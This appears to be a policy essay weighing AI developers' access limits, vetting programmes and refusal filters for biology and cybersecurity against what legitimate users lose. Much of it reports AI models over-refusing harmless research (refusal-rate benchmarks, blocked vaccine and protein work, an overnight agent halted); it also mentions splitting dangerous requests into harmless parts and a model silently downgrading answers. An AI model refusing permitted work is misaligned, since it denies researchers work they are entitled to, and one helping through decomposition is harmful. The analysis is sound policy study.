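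He is right about the short run. When a biologist's request was blocked, she got Opus 4.8, the same model she would have had if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back. Her other requests got a better model, and she could also ignore Fable 5 and keep using Opus. The crude filter was therefore less restrictive than a delay for nearly everyone, even though it favoured programmers over biologists.

A wide filter was probably also a little less protective than a delay, because it would miss some harmful requests, whereas the public cannot misuse a model before its release. A strict necessity test would therefore allow a developer to choose the delay, and the decision would depend on whether a few missed requests matter more than weeks of access for millions of people.

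In the long run, an early release can leave biologists worse off. Suppose a precise filter takes ten weeks if the developer holds the model back, but 30 weeks if it releases the model first, because only a small group of customers is then complaining. Everyone else gains ten weeks of access, while biologists wait 20 weeks longer for the full benefit. Within two months of Fable 5's launch, ordinary health questions became much easier to ask, but after five months Anthropic still blocked most biology research for the general public. It has opened a separate programme for vetted life scientists, and whether the remaining filter is acceptable depends on how well that programme works.

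### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and widens access as it learns more. Everyone else has none of the capability at first, but they may be safer because defenders can repair systems before attackers get the model.

Releasing a model to a small trusted group first is unlikely to reveal how criminals would misuse it, and rivals may release similar models before the next stage begins. To pass the necessity step, a developer should set conditions for widening access, such as having a tested classifier or completing a certain share of urgent repairs.

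A stage can also restrict what users receive instead of who gets access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. The company therefore built Mythos 5 into tools that give people only particular results, such as a security alert or a patch. Its code scanner, Claude Security, now uses Mythos 5.2 for customers on the Enterprise plan, even if they have not joined the programme for vetted cyber users.

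Many companies only want their software repaired, so this safeguard does little to limit them. A security researcher with an unusual problem may find no tool that fits. The safeguard is also imperfect, since attackers can sometimes work out a flaw from its patch. Still, for ordinary software maintenance, it looks less restrictive than making every company apply for direct access, and probably almost as safe.

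### When the weights are public

None of these measures works on a downloaded copy of a model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests offers some protection, but others can remove it by retraining the model at little cost. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that well-meaning users can weaken it by accident when they adapt a model for their work. Licences are also hard to enforce. Meta prohibited military use of its open models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

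Because nobody can withdraw public weights, mistakes also last longer. Suppose a developer learns a month after release that its model gives serious help to attackers. If it runs the model itself, it can tighten the filter that day, ending the extra danger after one month. If it has published the weights, the danger lasts until other open models offer the same help. If that happens six months after release, the same mistake does six times as much harm.

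Özcan and colleagues propose basing the openness of a release on how well the developer has demonstrated the model's safety. Most models could stay fully open. For advanced models that exceed a risk threshold but have clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights, much as UK Biobank and other medical databases restrict access to trusted users. Others could experiment with the model in a controlled sandbox without receiving its weights.

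Verified downloads are risky because a single leak makes the weights available to everyone. If 200 researchers each had a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%. A sandbox avoids this problem but limits the experiments researchers can run. Özcan and colleagues also want more research on safeguards inside the weights, such as erasing dangerous knowledge from a model or making it resist retraining. They consider these methods promising but early-stage.

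Refusing to publish a dangerous model's weights passes the necessity step more easily than refusing to offer the model at all, because the developer can't filter the use of public weights or recall them. The developer can still run the model for the public behind a filter. That would satisfy many users, but not a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to another company, or a scientist who studies how the weights work. For them, a sandbox or a verified download may be the least restrictive option. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

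## Admitting vetted users

A hired penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request, and a better filter won't help the developer distinguish them. Similarly, a vaccine researcher and someone who wants a virus to escape human antibodies may both ask which features of the virus's surface proteins those antibodies recognise. To answer only the legitimate user, the developer has to know something about who is asking.

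Users can explain their purpose in the request, but attackers can lie about theirs. A user's profession doesn't always reveal their intent either. According to Life.ru's *Anthropic закрыла учёным доступ к Claude из-за риска создания биооружия* (2026), a Russian summary of a New York Times story, Anthropic blocked several scientists whose biology research could have helped someone make a bioweapon, and it couldn't establish whether they had criminal aims.

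### Wybitul's proposal

The antibody question comes from *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025), which proposes giving dual-use answers only to verified users. Experts would divide a field into categories by risk, and the developer would choose a check for each category. In pathogen biology, basic knowledge might stay open to everyone, while gene-editing protocols would require an identity check and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. If the model produced an answer in a restricted category and the user lacked the right credential, the system would refuse and tell the user which check to complete.

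Refusing these questions by default would also make it harder to get dangerous information by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. An attacker who can't ask how to help a virus evade the immune system can often ask a series of ordinary questions whose answers together provide the same information. Under Wybitul's scheme, the attacker would need a credential as well as clever wording.

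The scheme works only if experts can separate the dangerous knowledge from what everybody needs. This seems possible in some cases, since the Chemical Weapons Convention lists both chemical weapons and their ingredients. But some harmful projects may use only knowledge that harmless work also needs. The developer also needs a classifier that recognises the dangerous knowledge, and credentials that legitimate users can get easily but attackers can't. An identity check costs less than $2 per user, but it mainly deters misuse and leaves a trail for investigators. A biosafety certificate is better evidence of training, though some countries don't issue one. Wybitul suggests that developers manually approve researchers in those countries, and warns that linking users' real names to their questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

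The case for verification is strong for requests that a developer would otherwise refuse. Users can accept the refusal, as before, or get verified. A filter with verification is therefore less restrictive than the same filter without it, and about as safe if the checks stop nearly every attacker.

Verification imposes a burden if the developer starts to require it for answers that used to be open to everyone. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That figure is an average over all users, and the share would be much higher for a virologist, but she would have to complete the check only once.

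### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave vetted organisations access to its Mythos Preview model. Fortune (2026) reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. About 50 organisations took part at first, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. On 2 June Anthropic admitted 150 more, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too.

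Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company as saying that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members could affect more than 100 million people. As a selection criterion, this measures how much good access would do, which makes sense if only a few organisations can have it, but it is a poor guide to how likely a member is to misuse the model. A small hospital with trustworthy staff would fail it.

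Other security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic opened in mid-April. It relaxed safeguards on weaker models but did not include Mythos. The blog AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude blocked its author's security work one morning and that Anthropic approved the author as an individual that afternoon. Two weeks after the programme opened, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders.

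In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access, all of which include Mythos. The table shows the levels as of early December, according to Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
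| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

No tier permits extortion, physical damage or mass destruction of data. The US government helps Anthropic review applicants for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier for current models without a new review.

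Under the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company may turn away an organisation if its main business is not defence or if Anthropic cannot confirm who it is. Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the capability or force the organisation to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

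### Programmes for biologists

Anthropic moved more slowly in biology. On 27 August it said that biologists and chemists would stay on its Opus models while it set up a programme with the US government. It had just enrolled the programme's first participants. By November, life scientists could apply for the newest Mythos model through the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approval for cybersecurity does not relax the biology safeguards, so a company that does both kinds of work needs both approvals.

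OpenAI first opened its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to select institutions that already had service agreements with the company. Approved users got more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still blocked help with weapons.

OpenAI has since begun letting organisations apply to use its general models for biology with fewer restrictions, or request access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for life-science research. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers as of November. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Research offers stronger models, including GPT-6 Rosalind Research, to a limited set of organisations.

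Applicants for GPT-Rosalind generally need an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI. The head of a laboratory at a US university can instead apply through a separate Academic Plan. University laboratories outside the US need an institutional agreement, and independent biologists have no obvious way to get access.

### What the checks can establish

Anthropic and OpenAI both check identity, institution, purpose and security, but they ask for different proof. The table compares Anthropic's cyber programme with OpenAI's biology programmes.

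| Check | Anthropic, cybersecurity | OpenAI, biology | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie | Government ID for GPT-Rosalind | What the person intends |
| Institution | Legal name, address and business registration | Affiliation and authority to apply | Whether every employee is honest |
| Purpose | A description of the work, with proof of experience for Red Team Access | Research consistent with the institution's mission | Whether users keep to the stated purpose |
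| Security | Strong login checks for everyone, background checks and controlled devices for the higher tiers | Controls against insiders and stolen accounts | Whether a skilled thief can still get in |

The identity check is the easiest to pass. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says it should take less than five minutes, and the company accepts documents from most countries. The check would stop someone who has no documents or gives a false name, but not an attacker willing to use their real name.

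Proof of past work is harder to fake. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it was recently credited in public for finding a flaw or holds a recognised accreditation. A firm with neither can qualify by showing that it registered at least a year ago, employs two certified testers and has done real work for a client in the past 12 months. An attacker could build such a record, but it would take time and some money.

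For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's *Request access* asked that the research have a clear public benefit and that a named person be accountable for safety. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the form for using OpenAI's general models, applicants promise to report unauthorised access within 24 hours. Most must also cover OpenAI's losses if someone sues over use that breaks the terms. A large university can probably accept that risk, but a laboratory with five staff may not be able to, even though no rule excludes it for being small.

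### When one malicious user is worth accepting

Suppose 10,000 legitimate users and five malicious ones apply for access to a model, and vetting rejects 15% of the legitimate applicants and 80% of the malicious ones. On average, it admits 8,500 legitimate applicants and one malicious one, and rejects 1,500 legitimate applicants and four malicious ones.

Let *v* be how much more a legitimate user gains in a year from the model than from a less capable one, and let *H* be the extra harm expected from one malicious user.

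| Policy | Legitimate users admitted | Malicious users admitted | Gain minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vet applicants | 8,500 | 1 | 8,500*v* − *H* |
| Admit everyone | 10,000 | 5 | 10,000*v* − 5*H* |

Vetting is better than admitting nobody if the expected harm from a malicious user, *H*, is less than 8,500 times the yearly value of access to a legitimate user, *v*. It is better than admitting everyone if *H* is more than 375*v*, because it turns away 375 legitimate users for each malicious one it stops. If *v* is $2,000, vetting is the best of the three policies when *H* is between $750,000 and $17 million. An attacker with a one-in-ten chance of causing an extra $20 million of damage would do $2 million of expected harm, which is within that range. If *H* were below the range, vetting would be disproportionate.

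With a biology model, the harm could be far greater. If a malicious user would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people, admitting one would cause ten expected deaths. To offset those deaths, the 8,500 researchers would have to save more than ten lives a year with the model's help, or about one for every 850 researchers. That seems plausible if many of them develop drugs. But if the chance were one in a thousand, each researcher would have to save more than one life a year, which is hard to believe. The developer should then tighten the vetting or withhold the model.

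One malicious admission is also an average. If the five malicious applicants are admitted or rejected independently, there is a 33% chance that none gets in and a 26% chance that at least two do. If monitoring after admission stops half of those who get in before they do any damage, the developer can tolerate twice as many malicious admissions.

### Why developers start small

Account thieves may be a bigger problem than malicious applicants. If they take over one in every thousand accounts each year, 8,500 admitted users would lose eight or nine accounts. Halving the thefts would keep out about four intruders, while making the vetting perfect would keep out only one more malicious applicant. Some thieves would have no use for an exploit or a virus, but they could sell the account to somebody who did.

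This helps explain why Anthropic requires so much security from applicants it already trusts. Members must replace API keys, which let software log in to the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow these keys and will require a form of login that phishing can't defeat. Starting with a few well-defended organisations leaves fewer accounts to steal.

Anthropic also wanted to give defenders a head start. In August it explained that Glasswing gave them time to repair important software before criminals got similar models. Admitting thousands of organisations in April would have made it more likely that a criminal also got access, which would have ended the head start. This reason for limiting access gets weaker each month as rival and open models catch up.

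In June, Anthropic gave another reason for not releasing Mythos Preview generally. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber capabilities. Fable 5 came out with filters a week later, but professional testers still needed vetting for much of their work.

Developers also have a limited number of reviewers. OpenAI called the GPT-Rosalind preview a limited release and told organisations it couldn't admit that they might qualify later. Anthropic's backlog for Red Team Access suggests that its reviewers can't keep up either. A staff shortage is a good reason for a short delay but a poor one for a lasting exclusion, because a developer can hire more people. If each application takes three hours, 10,000 applications would need about 18 full-time reviewers. At $200,000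 each, they would cost $3.6 million a year, or $360 an applicant. Reviews for Specialized Access would be harder to expand, because Anthropic doesn't control how many officials the US government assigns to them.

The programme has become more open in some respects. In October Anthropic wasn't reviewing applications from companies that wanted to build Defense Access into products for their customers. By December it was reviewing them, as long as the customers couldn't direct the model or see its raw output.

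### Testing the criteria themselves

Even when vetting is less restrictive than excluding everyone, its criteria can be stricter than necessary. Suppose a developer wants to keep a capability away from people who would misuse it or lose control of it, and admits only large institutions because they have security teams and personnel checks. Size is only a rough sign of whether an applicant can be trusted with the capability, so the rule could turn away a careful laboratory with five staff and admit a careless university.

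Sponsorship is one alternative. Anthropic already uses a version of it for discounted subscriptions. It verifies the head of a laboratory, who then adds the other researchers. OpenAI's Academic Plan also relies on the head of the laboratory. For a more dangerous capability, an established institution could vouch for a small laboratory and lose its own access if it vouched carelessly.

Suppose sponsorship would let in 1,000 of the 1,500 legitimate applicants whom the earlier vetting rejected, and raise the average number of malicious users admitted from 1 to 1.1. A strict necessity test would still allow the original criteria, but on Bilchitz's approach sponsorship counts as an alternative because it keeps nearly 98% of the protection. It also admits legitimate users at a rate of 10,000 for each additional malicious one, a better ratio than the 8,500 to one the developer has already accepted.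 A developer that thinks the original programme is worth its risk should therefore add sponsorship.

Supervised use is another option. Anthropic lets approved security firms use the model on a customer's behalf, provided the customer receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. A small hospital can have its systems tested this way without passing vetting itself. Supervised use is less useful to an independent researcher, who needs to experiment.

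As an individual, she can get Defense Access and confirm that a flaw is real, but she can't apply for the tier that permits exploit development. A narrower permission might help, letting her develop exploits only for programs whose owners have invited outside testing. Anthropic would need a reliable way to check that the code she submits belongs to such a program. Both companies already divide their permissions by risk, and Anthropic gives applicants a lower tier they qualify for while it considers them for a higher one.

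Anthropic accepts individual testing certificates, but only as part of an organisation's application. A certificate is evidence of skill, but a skilled tester may still have an insecure laptop. The organisation is supposed to reduce such risks through background checks and devices it controls. A developer could instead give individuals a locked-down workspace on the developer's own computers, check their backgrounds itself and charge for the service. If that worked equally well, the rule against individuals applying on their own would be unnecessary.

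Rules about nationality need the most justification under the standard of the Pharmacy judgment. Anthropic's worry about compelled access is legitimate, since a government could force an honest laboratory to hand over its account. But the danger depends on the country and the capability, so it doesn't justify admitting organisations from only one country. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries after its June expansion.

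OpenAI's Academic Plan includes free seats and is open only to US universities. If OpenAI limited it to one country to save money, the proportionality test barely applies to the subsidy, and OpenAI could let foreign laboratories apply on the same terms and pay for their seats. If it did so because of danger, OpenAI should explain why a laboratory in Toronto is riskier than one in Boston with the same staff and controls.

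For the most sensitive tier, a foreign government could do part of the vetting. Britain's cybersecurity agency probably knows more than Anthropic about who runs the British power grid, and could confirm that a testing team is genuine. The US government might still object to some applicants, but judging each team and the risk in its country would be less restrictive than a rule against foreigners.

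## What legitimate users lose

A laboratory that fails OpenAI's or Anthropic's vetting can still use the company's ordinary models, a rival's model, an open model or a textbook. It loses only the difference between the restricted capability and the best of these substitutes. The total loss also depends on how many people are in the same position and how long the limit lasts:

loss = (value with the capability − value with the best substitute) × number of users × time

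Marginal risk follows the same logic for attackers.

### A student and a drug designer

The same drop in quality can barely affect one user and deprive another of months of work. Suppose a restricted model gets 95% of steps right and the fallback gets 90%. A biology student who asks 20 questions a month gets one more wrong answer each month, and loses ten minutes when she notices that it contradicts her textbook. A drug designer needs 30 correct steps in a row, and can check them only with a week-long laboratory test. Each attempt has a 21% chance of success with the restricted model and a 4% chance with the fallback, so she gets about a fifth as much done. Over six months, she loses the equivalent of 21 weeks of work, compared with an hour for the student.

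If the limit affects 100,000 students and 200 designers, the students lose 100,000 hours in total and the designers about 168,000. But the designers may have a better substitute than the fallback. If a rival's model gets 94% of steps right, each designer loses about seven weeks instead of 21.

bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a real comparison. Two researchers asked several models to explain how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, helps remove human cells from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused. The older Opus 5 wrote a report that one of the researchers, an expert in the method, graded at 75%. Four open models earned between 60% and 85%, at a cost of 4 to 99 cents a report. The refusal therefore cost the researchers little more than the trouble of using a second model. This was a single question with a single judge, though, and it asked for a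 summary of published work. Open models may be further behind at designing a molecule.

Evidence conflicts on how good the substitutes are for security work. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) mentions two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best US models, whereas AISI put leading open models four to seven months behind. If the Chinese systems have caught up, a security tester who can't use the best US model loses almost nothing, as long as she is allowed to use a Chinese one. A bank or hospital might forbid that, a restriction criminals don't face.

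Some people would go without access even if the developer lifted the limit. Leicht points out in *Cut Off* that the most advanced models need so much computing power that developers struggle to serve everyone who wants them. If Anthropic had had enough chips to serve only 500 organisations in April, admitting only 50 to Glasswing would have denied access to at most 450 others, even if thousands wanted it.

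### Five kinds of loss

| Loss | A way to measure it | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked requests | Experts judge a random sample of blocked requests | How much each answer would have been worth |
| Delayed research | The developer admits equally qualified laboratories in random order and compares how soon they reach the same milestone | Projects that nobody starts |
| Unrepaired software flaws | Researchers compare repairs in similar programs with and without access | Whether users install the repairs |
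| Money and time spent on verification | Applicants record fees, staff hours and waiting time, including those who fail | Organisations that never apply |
| Questions people stop asking | The developer compares how often the same users ask about a subject before and after a filter changes | Whether they got a good answer elsewhere |

A developer with 300 qualified applicants and room for 100 must turn away 200 of them however it chooses. Choosing by lottery would add almost no burden, and comparing the applicants admitted with those turned away would give direct evidence of what access is worth.

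A developer can estimate what legitimate users would lose before it blocks a type of request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rating each type on five properties. Three cover harm and technical complexity. The other two are the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users are likely to make the request. Multiplying these two gives a rough estimate of the value users would lose.

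### Refusals of harmless work

Most published figures on lost value are refusal rates. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design tasks in sets of three. The tasks in each set differed only in their target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled germ. Refusal rates on the human proteins ranged from 0% to 91.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of these harmless tasks, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6. Both versions refused every task in the most dangerous group, so the stricter version blocked nothing more there. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused only 3% of the harmless tasks, but it also let through almost a fifth of the most dangerous ones.

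Biologists increasingly use a language model to run a chain of specialised tools, and Weidener and colleagues warn that one refusal ends the chain. On harmless tasks, the four Claude models they tested refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 39% of requests to design a new protein and 48% of requests to design a sequence. If refusals were independent, a project with one task of each kind would finish 28% of the time.

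*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 144 harmless biology questions to 52 models, most of which answered over 98% of them. Opus 4.7 refused about 21%, far below its 77% refusal rate in *RefusalBench*. Both figures can be right, because *RefusalBench* consists of practical protein engineering, while *BioTIER* mixes general biology with harmless questions about risky subjects. A company or a critic could therefore choose questions that produce the refusal rate they want. To estimate the actual loss, testers would have to weight the questions by how often legitimate users ask them.

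Stronger protection doesn't always block many harmless requests. When Marshall and colleagues first tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it refused 45.5% of the questions they thought it should refuse. A few weeks later, it refused 73.5% and still answered nearly all the harmless ones.

Some refusals also prevent very little harm. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models refused 61 analyses adapted from published research and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for the research and from 1% to 62% for the hazards. Nearly every combination refused the research tasks more often than the hazardous ones. One research task is a request for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom development, and the word "toxin" could set off a filter. One hazardous task is a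 request for help producing a protein that only the attached file identifies as a toxin. Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that an ideal model would accept all the research tasks, since some could be dual-use. They conclude from the wide range of refusal rates that developers don't agree on how much research value to give up for safety.

Security workers have a similar problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests, but 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about making a system more secure. The models refused more often when students said they had permission (21.8%) than when they didn't say so (11.6%). When the researchers removed that statement from the requests containing it, the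 rate fell to 13.7%.

These figures are probably too high, because in a sample of 200 answers, the automatic count classed 50% as refusals and human judges only 35%. The models also date from 2024. But the result about permission helps explain why vetting is useful, since an unchecked claim of permission may be false.

### What refusals and complaints fail to count

A count of refusals overstates the loss when a user rewords her question and gets an answer a minute later. It also includes refusals of people who meant harm. But it understates the loss when users give up. Suppose virologists ask a model 1,000 questions a week before a new filter and 300 afterwards, of which the filter blocks 60. The count is 60, although the model now answers 760 fewer questions. If the virologists were excluded entirely, the count would be zero, because they couldn't send any requests.

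Complaints can understate what users lose, because they come only from people who notice a loss and have time to write about it. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts that, at launch, Fable 5 redirected requests to an older model without telling the user if they looked like attempts to copy Fable 5. Anthropic apologised and made these safeguards visible two days later. Until then, users who got a worse answer for this reason might never have known. Complaints can also exaggerate a loss, since a single absurd refusal can attract thousands of angry comments after the developer has fixed it.

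Complaints can reveal losses that tests miss. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says a biology filter stopped an AI agent they had left working overnight before a deadline. The user lost a night's work, which a count would record as one refusal. A virologist in Taiwan writes that their university has no institutional account through which to apply for fuller access, and a doctoral student in the United States reports being limited in half of their work. These reports are unverified, and people who had no trouble had little reason to post. Still, the complaints suggest that OpenAI should look for losses among scientists who pay for their own subscriptions.

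### Patients and people with insecure systems

Users often bear only a small part of the loss from a refusal. If a model won't help a volunteer secure the open-source program she maintains, she may lose an evening, while everyone who runs the program stays exposed to attack. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure such programs, after giving $4 million to open-source security groups through Glasswing. These figures don't measure how much safer the programs became.

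Epoch AI's count of serious flaws at 21 organisations is better evidence of the benefit to defenders. By May, the count was about 3.6 times its 2025 level. However, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. The Stimson Center argues that software maintainers often can't keep up with the reports they already get. Suppose a model finds 100 serious flaws a month in a program whose maintainers can repair 30. A limit that cuts discoveries to 50 does not reduce repairs, though the maintainers might miss some of the worst flaws. If the limit cuts discoveries to 20, or if the model would also have written the patches, people who rely on the program are less safe.

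Limits on one model can also hurt users of other models. About 100 security leaders said the June suspension disarmed defenders (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Experts also warned during the suspension that developers afraid of punishment might remove abilities that defenders already use, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

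Patients lose when a treatment reaches them later. If a drug would save 1,200 lives a year, delaying it by a month means 100 more deaths. But a month's delay in the laboratory doesn't always delay the drug by a month. If the clinical trial couldn't have started until two months after the design was finished anyway, patients lose nothing. They also lose little if another laboratory brings out an equally good drug first, even though the chemist whose work was delayed may have lost years of effort.

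### The biologist's objection and the reply

cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an essay by an anonymous biologist from June 2026, argues that Anthropic has not justified such losses. All technology is dual-use, the biologist writes, so the possibility of misuse is not enough to justify strong regulation. Anyone who wants it must show that the balance of harm and benefit is "uniquely imbalanced". The essay complains that outsiders can't inspect the tests behind Anthropic's claims about biological risk. Its author examined one of the company's public biology benchmarks and reported several errors, including a question about a human organ whose data came from a mouse. Meanwhile, Fable 5 was blocking questions about health and coursework.

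The demand to show that harm outweighs good is aimed mainly at government regulation, but it is also fair to apply it to a company's filter that blocks nearly all of biology. It is easier to meet for a narrow filter, because AI help with biology as a whole probably does much more good than harm, while that is less clear for help with making a virus spread more easily. Anthropic should therefore have to show that harm outweighs good for each subject it blocks, but not for the whole technology.

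The essay also argues that slow experiments hold biology back more than a shortage of intelligence does. If so, drug designers lose less from using a weaker model than Anthropic's reports of tenfold speed-ups suggest. Slow experiments would also delay a weapon-maker. But unless they would hinder weapons more than medicines, the biologist can't cite them to play down the danger while also claiming, as the essay does, that these models could save millions of lives.

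A defender of Anthropic can reply that blocked users are easier to see than prevented attacks. A student who can't get help with her homework may post a screenshot, while someone who abandons a plan for a weapon because the model wouldn't help is unlikely to tell anyone. So even if a filter stopped every attack, the public would hear mostly from the harmless users it blocked.

Even the cases Anthropic detects are hard to classify, and the company is uncertain about the scientists it blocked. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. In one case, a user wanted help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. If all 35 efforts were legitimate, 35 groups would have lost some of their research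 by being blocked. If one was a weapons project, the benefit of stopping it could outweigh the other groups' combined losses.

Prevented attacks may leave no evidence, but the lack of evidence doesn't show that any were prevented. Someone could use the same argument to defend a filter on cooking questions. Some of the losses from restrictions are invisible too, including those of patients who are treated late. Anthropic therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on observing attacks, such as trials of how much a model helps novices, and it should let outsiders examine it.

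### Losses to small laboratories and poorer countries

*When AI safety blocks vaccine research* describes a researcher who asked three AI systems to help design a Lassa fever vaccine when Nigeria's government called for one. ChatGPT and Claude restricted their help, while the Chinese model DeepSeek helped design the parts of the vaccine that the immune system should recognise. The researcher probably lost little, because DeepSeek was a good substitute, but worries that safeguards will most hinder people who study local diseases in countries with few resources. Leicht similarly expects start-ups and countries outside the United States to wait longer for the best models.

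Suppose one limit takes an hour from each of 10,000 scientists, and another takes 2,000 hours from each of five small laboratories. Both take 10,000 hours in total, but the second probably does more damage. Most scientists can make up an hour, while a laboratory that loses a year of one person's work might miss a grant and close. A careful estimate would include the closure, so the second limit so far counts for more only because its consequences are worse.

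Whether to give extra weight to losses for people who have less is a moral question. If verification costs $2,000, it takes 4% of a small laboratory's $50,000 budget but only 0.04% of a $5 million budget. Someone who values each dollar in inverse proportion to the budget would count the small laboratory's loss 100 times as heavily. Some extra weight seems right, because the small laboratory must give up something more important to pay the same bill. But 100 is hard to defend as an exact figure, so a developer should publish its estimate with and without the weight.

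Anyone who gives extra weight to a Nigerian laboratory's loss should also give extra weight to the harm that the limit might prevent in Nigeria. A pandemic would probably kill a larger share of people in countries with few hospitals, so extra weight for poorer countries doesn't always favour a looser limit.

A proportionality test favours helping the people a limit hurts most, which often takes little work when there are few of them. Reviewing five laboratories individually might take a developer 50 hours and save the laboratories 10,000. But reviewing 10,000 scientists individually to save each of them an hour would take more time than it saved.

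## Weighing prevented harm against lost value

Even after a developer narrows a limit as far as it can, some people will still lose something so that others are safer. Critics say that weighing that loss against the added safety is only guesswork. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, tried to show that balancing can follow rules, and his account is among the most influential.

### Alexy's law of balancing

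The central rule in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) is the law of balancing, which holds that the more a measure damages one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. To apply it, a court rates both the damage and the importance of the competing aim as light, moderate or serious, then compares the two. The court judges the aim's importance by the damage that aim would suffer if the authority did nothing.

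The German Constitutional Court's ruling on cigarette warnings is a simple example. Requiring manufacturers to print a warning interferes only lightly with their freedom to do business, whereas banning all tobacco products would interfere seriously. Because the health risks of smoking are serious, the Court was weighing a light burden against a strong reason, and it called the result "obvious".

### The weight formula

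Alexy also expressed the comparison as a formula. It gives light, moderate and serious the values 1, 2 and 4, and adds two more factors:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the right that the measure restricts, and the bottom line the interest that it protects. *I* is the intensity of the damage to each. *A* is abstract weight, meaning how important the right or interest is in general. Alexy thinks that life, for instance, outranks the general freedom to do as one likes. *R* is the reliability of the evidence, which counts as 1 if it is reliable, ½ if it is plausible, and ¼ if it is merely not obviously false. (Alexy writes *W* for abstract weight as well as for the result. Borowski, in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, recommends separate symbols.)

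If *W* is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If *W* is below 1, the measure passes, as the cigarette warnings do with a score of ¼.

Suppose an access limit is meant to prevent a serious harm but causes researchers a moderate, undisputed loss. If the two interests have equal abstract weight, those weights cancel out and the result depends on the evidence of harm.

| Evidence of the harm | Loss to researchers | Harm prevented | W | Result |
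|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × 1 = 4 | ½ | The limit passes |
| Plausible | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × ½ = 2 | 1 | Tie |
| Barely supported | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × ¼ = 1 | 2 | The limit fails |

Alexy finds the middle row's figures in a German judgment on cannabis. The Constitutional Court upheld a ban even though it thought it merely tenable that the ban was necessary to protect public health. Alexy infers that the judges must have considered the loss of liberty moderate at most, because a serious loss would have raised *W* to 2.

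When the prevented harm and the lost value weigh the same, Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature. Borowski adds that giving the government the benefit of the doubt is a substantive decision that does not follow from the structure of the test. An elected parliament has a good claim to that benefit, but an AI developer has a weaker one because it is unelected.

If life had an abstract weight of 4 and freedom of research a weight of 2, the limit in the bottom row of the table would tie instead of failing. Equal weights seem fairer when a limit also delays medicines, because lives are then at stake on both sides. Duarte (2026), in *Una vez más*, would remove abstract weight, since the law of balancing refers only to what each side gains or loses in the particular case.

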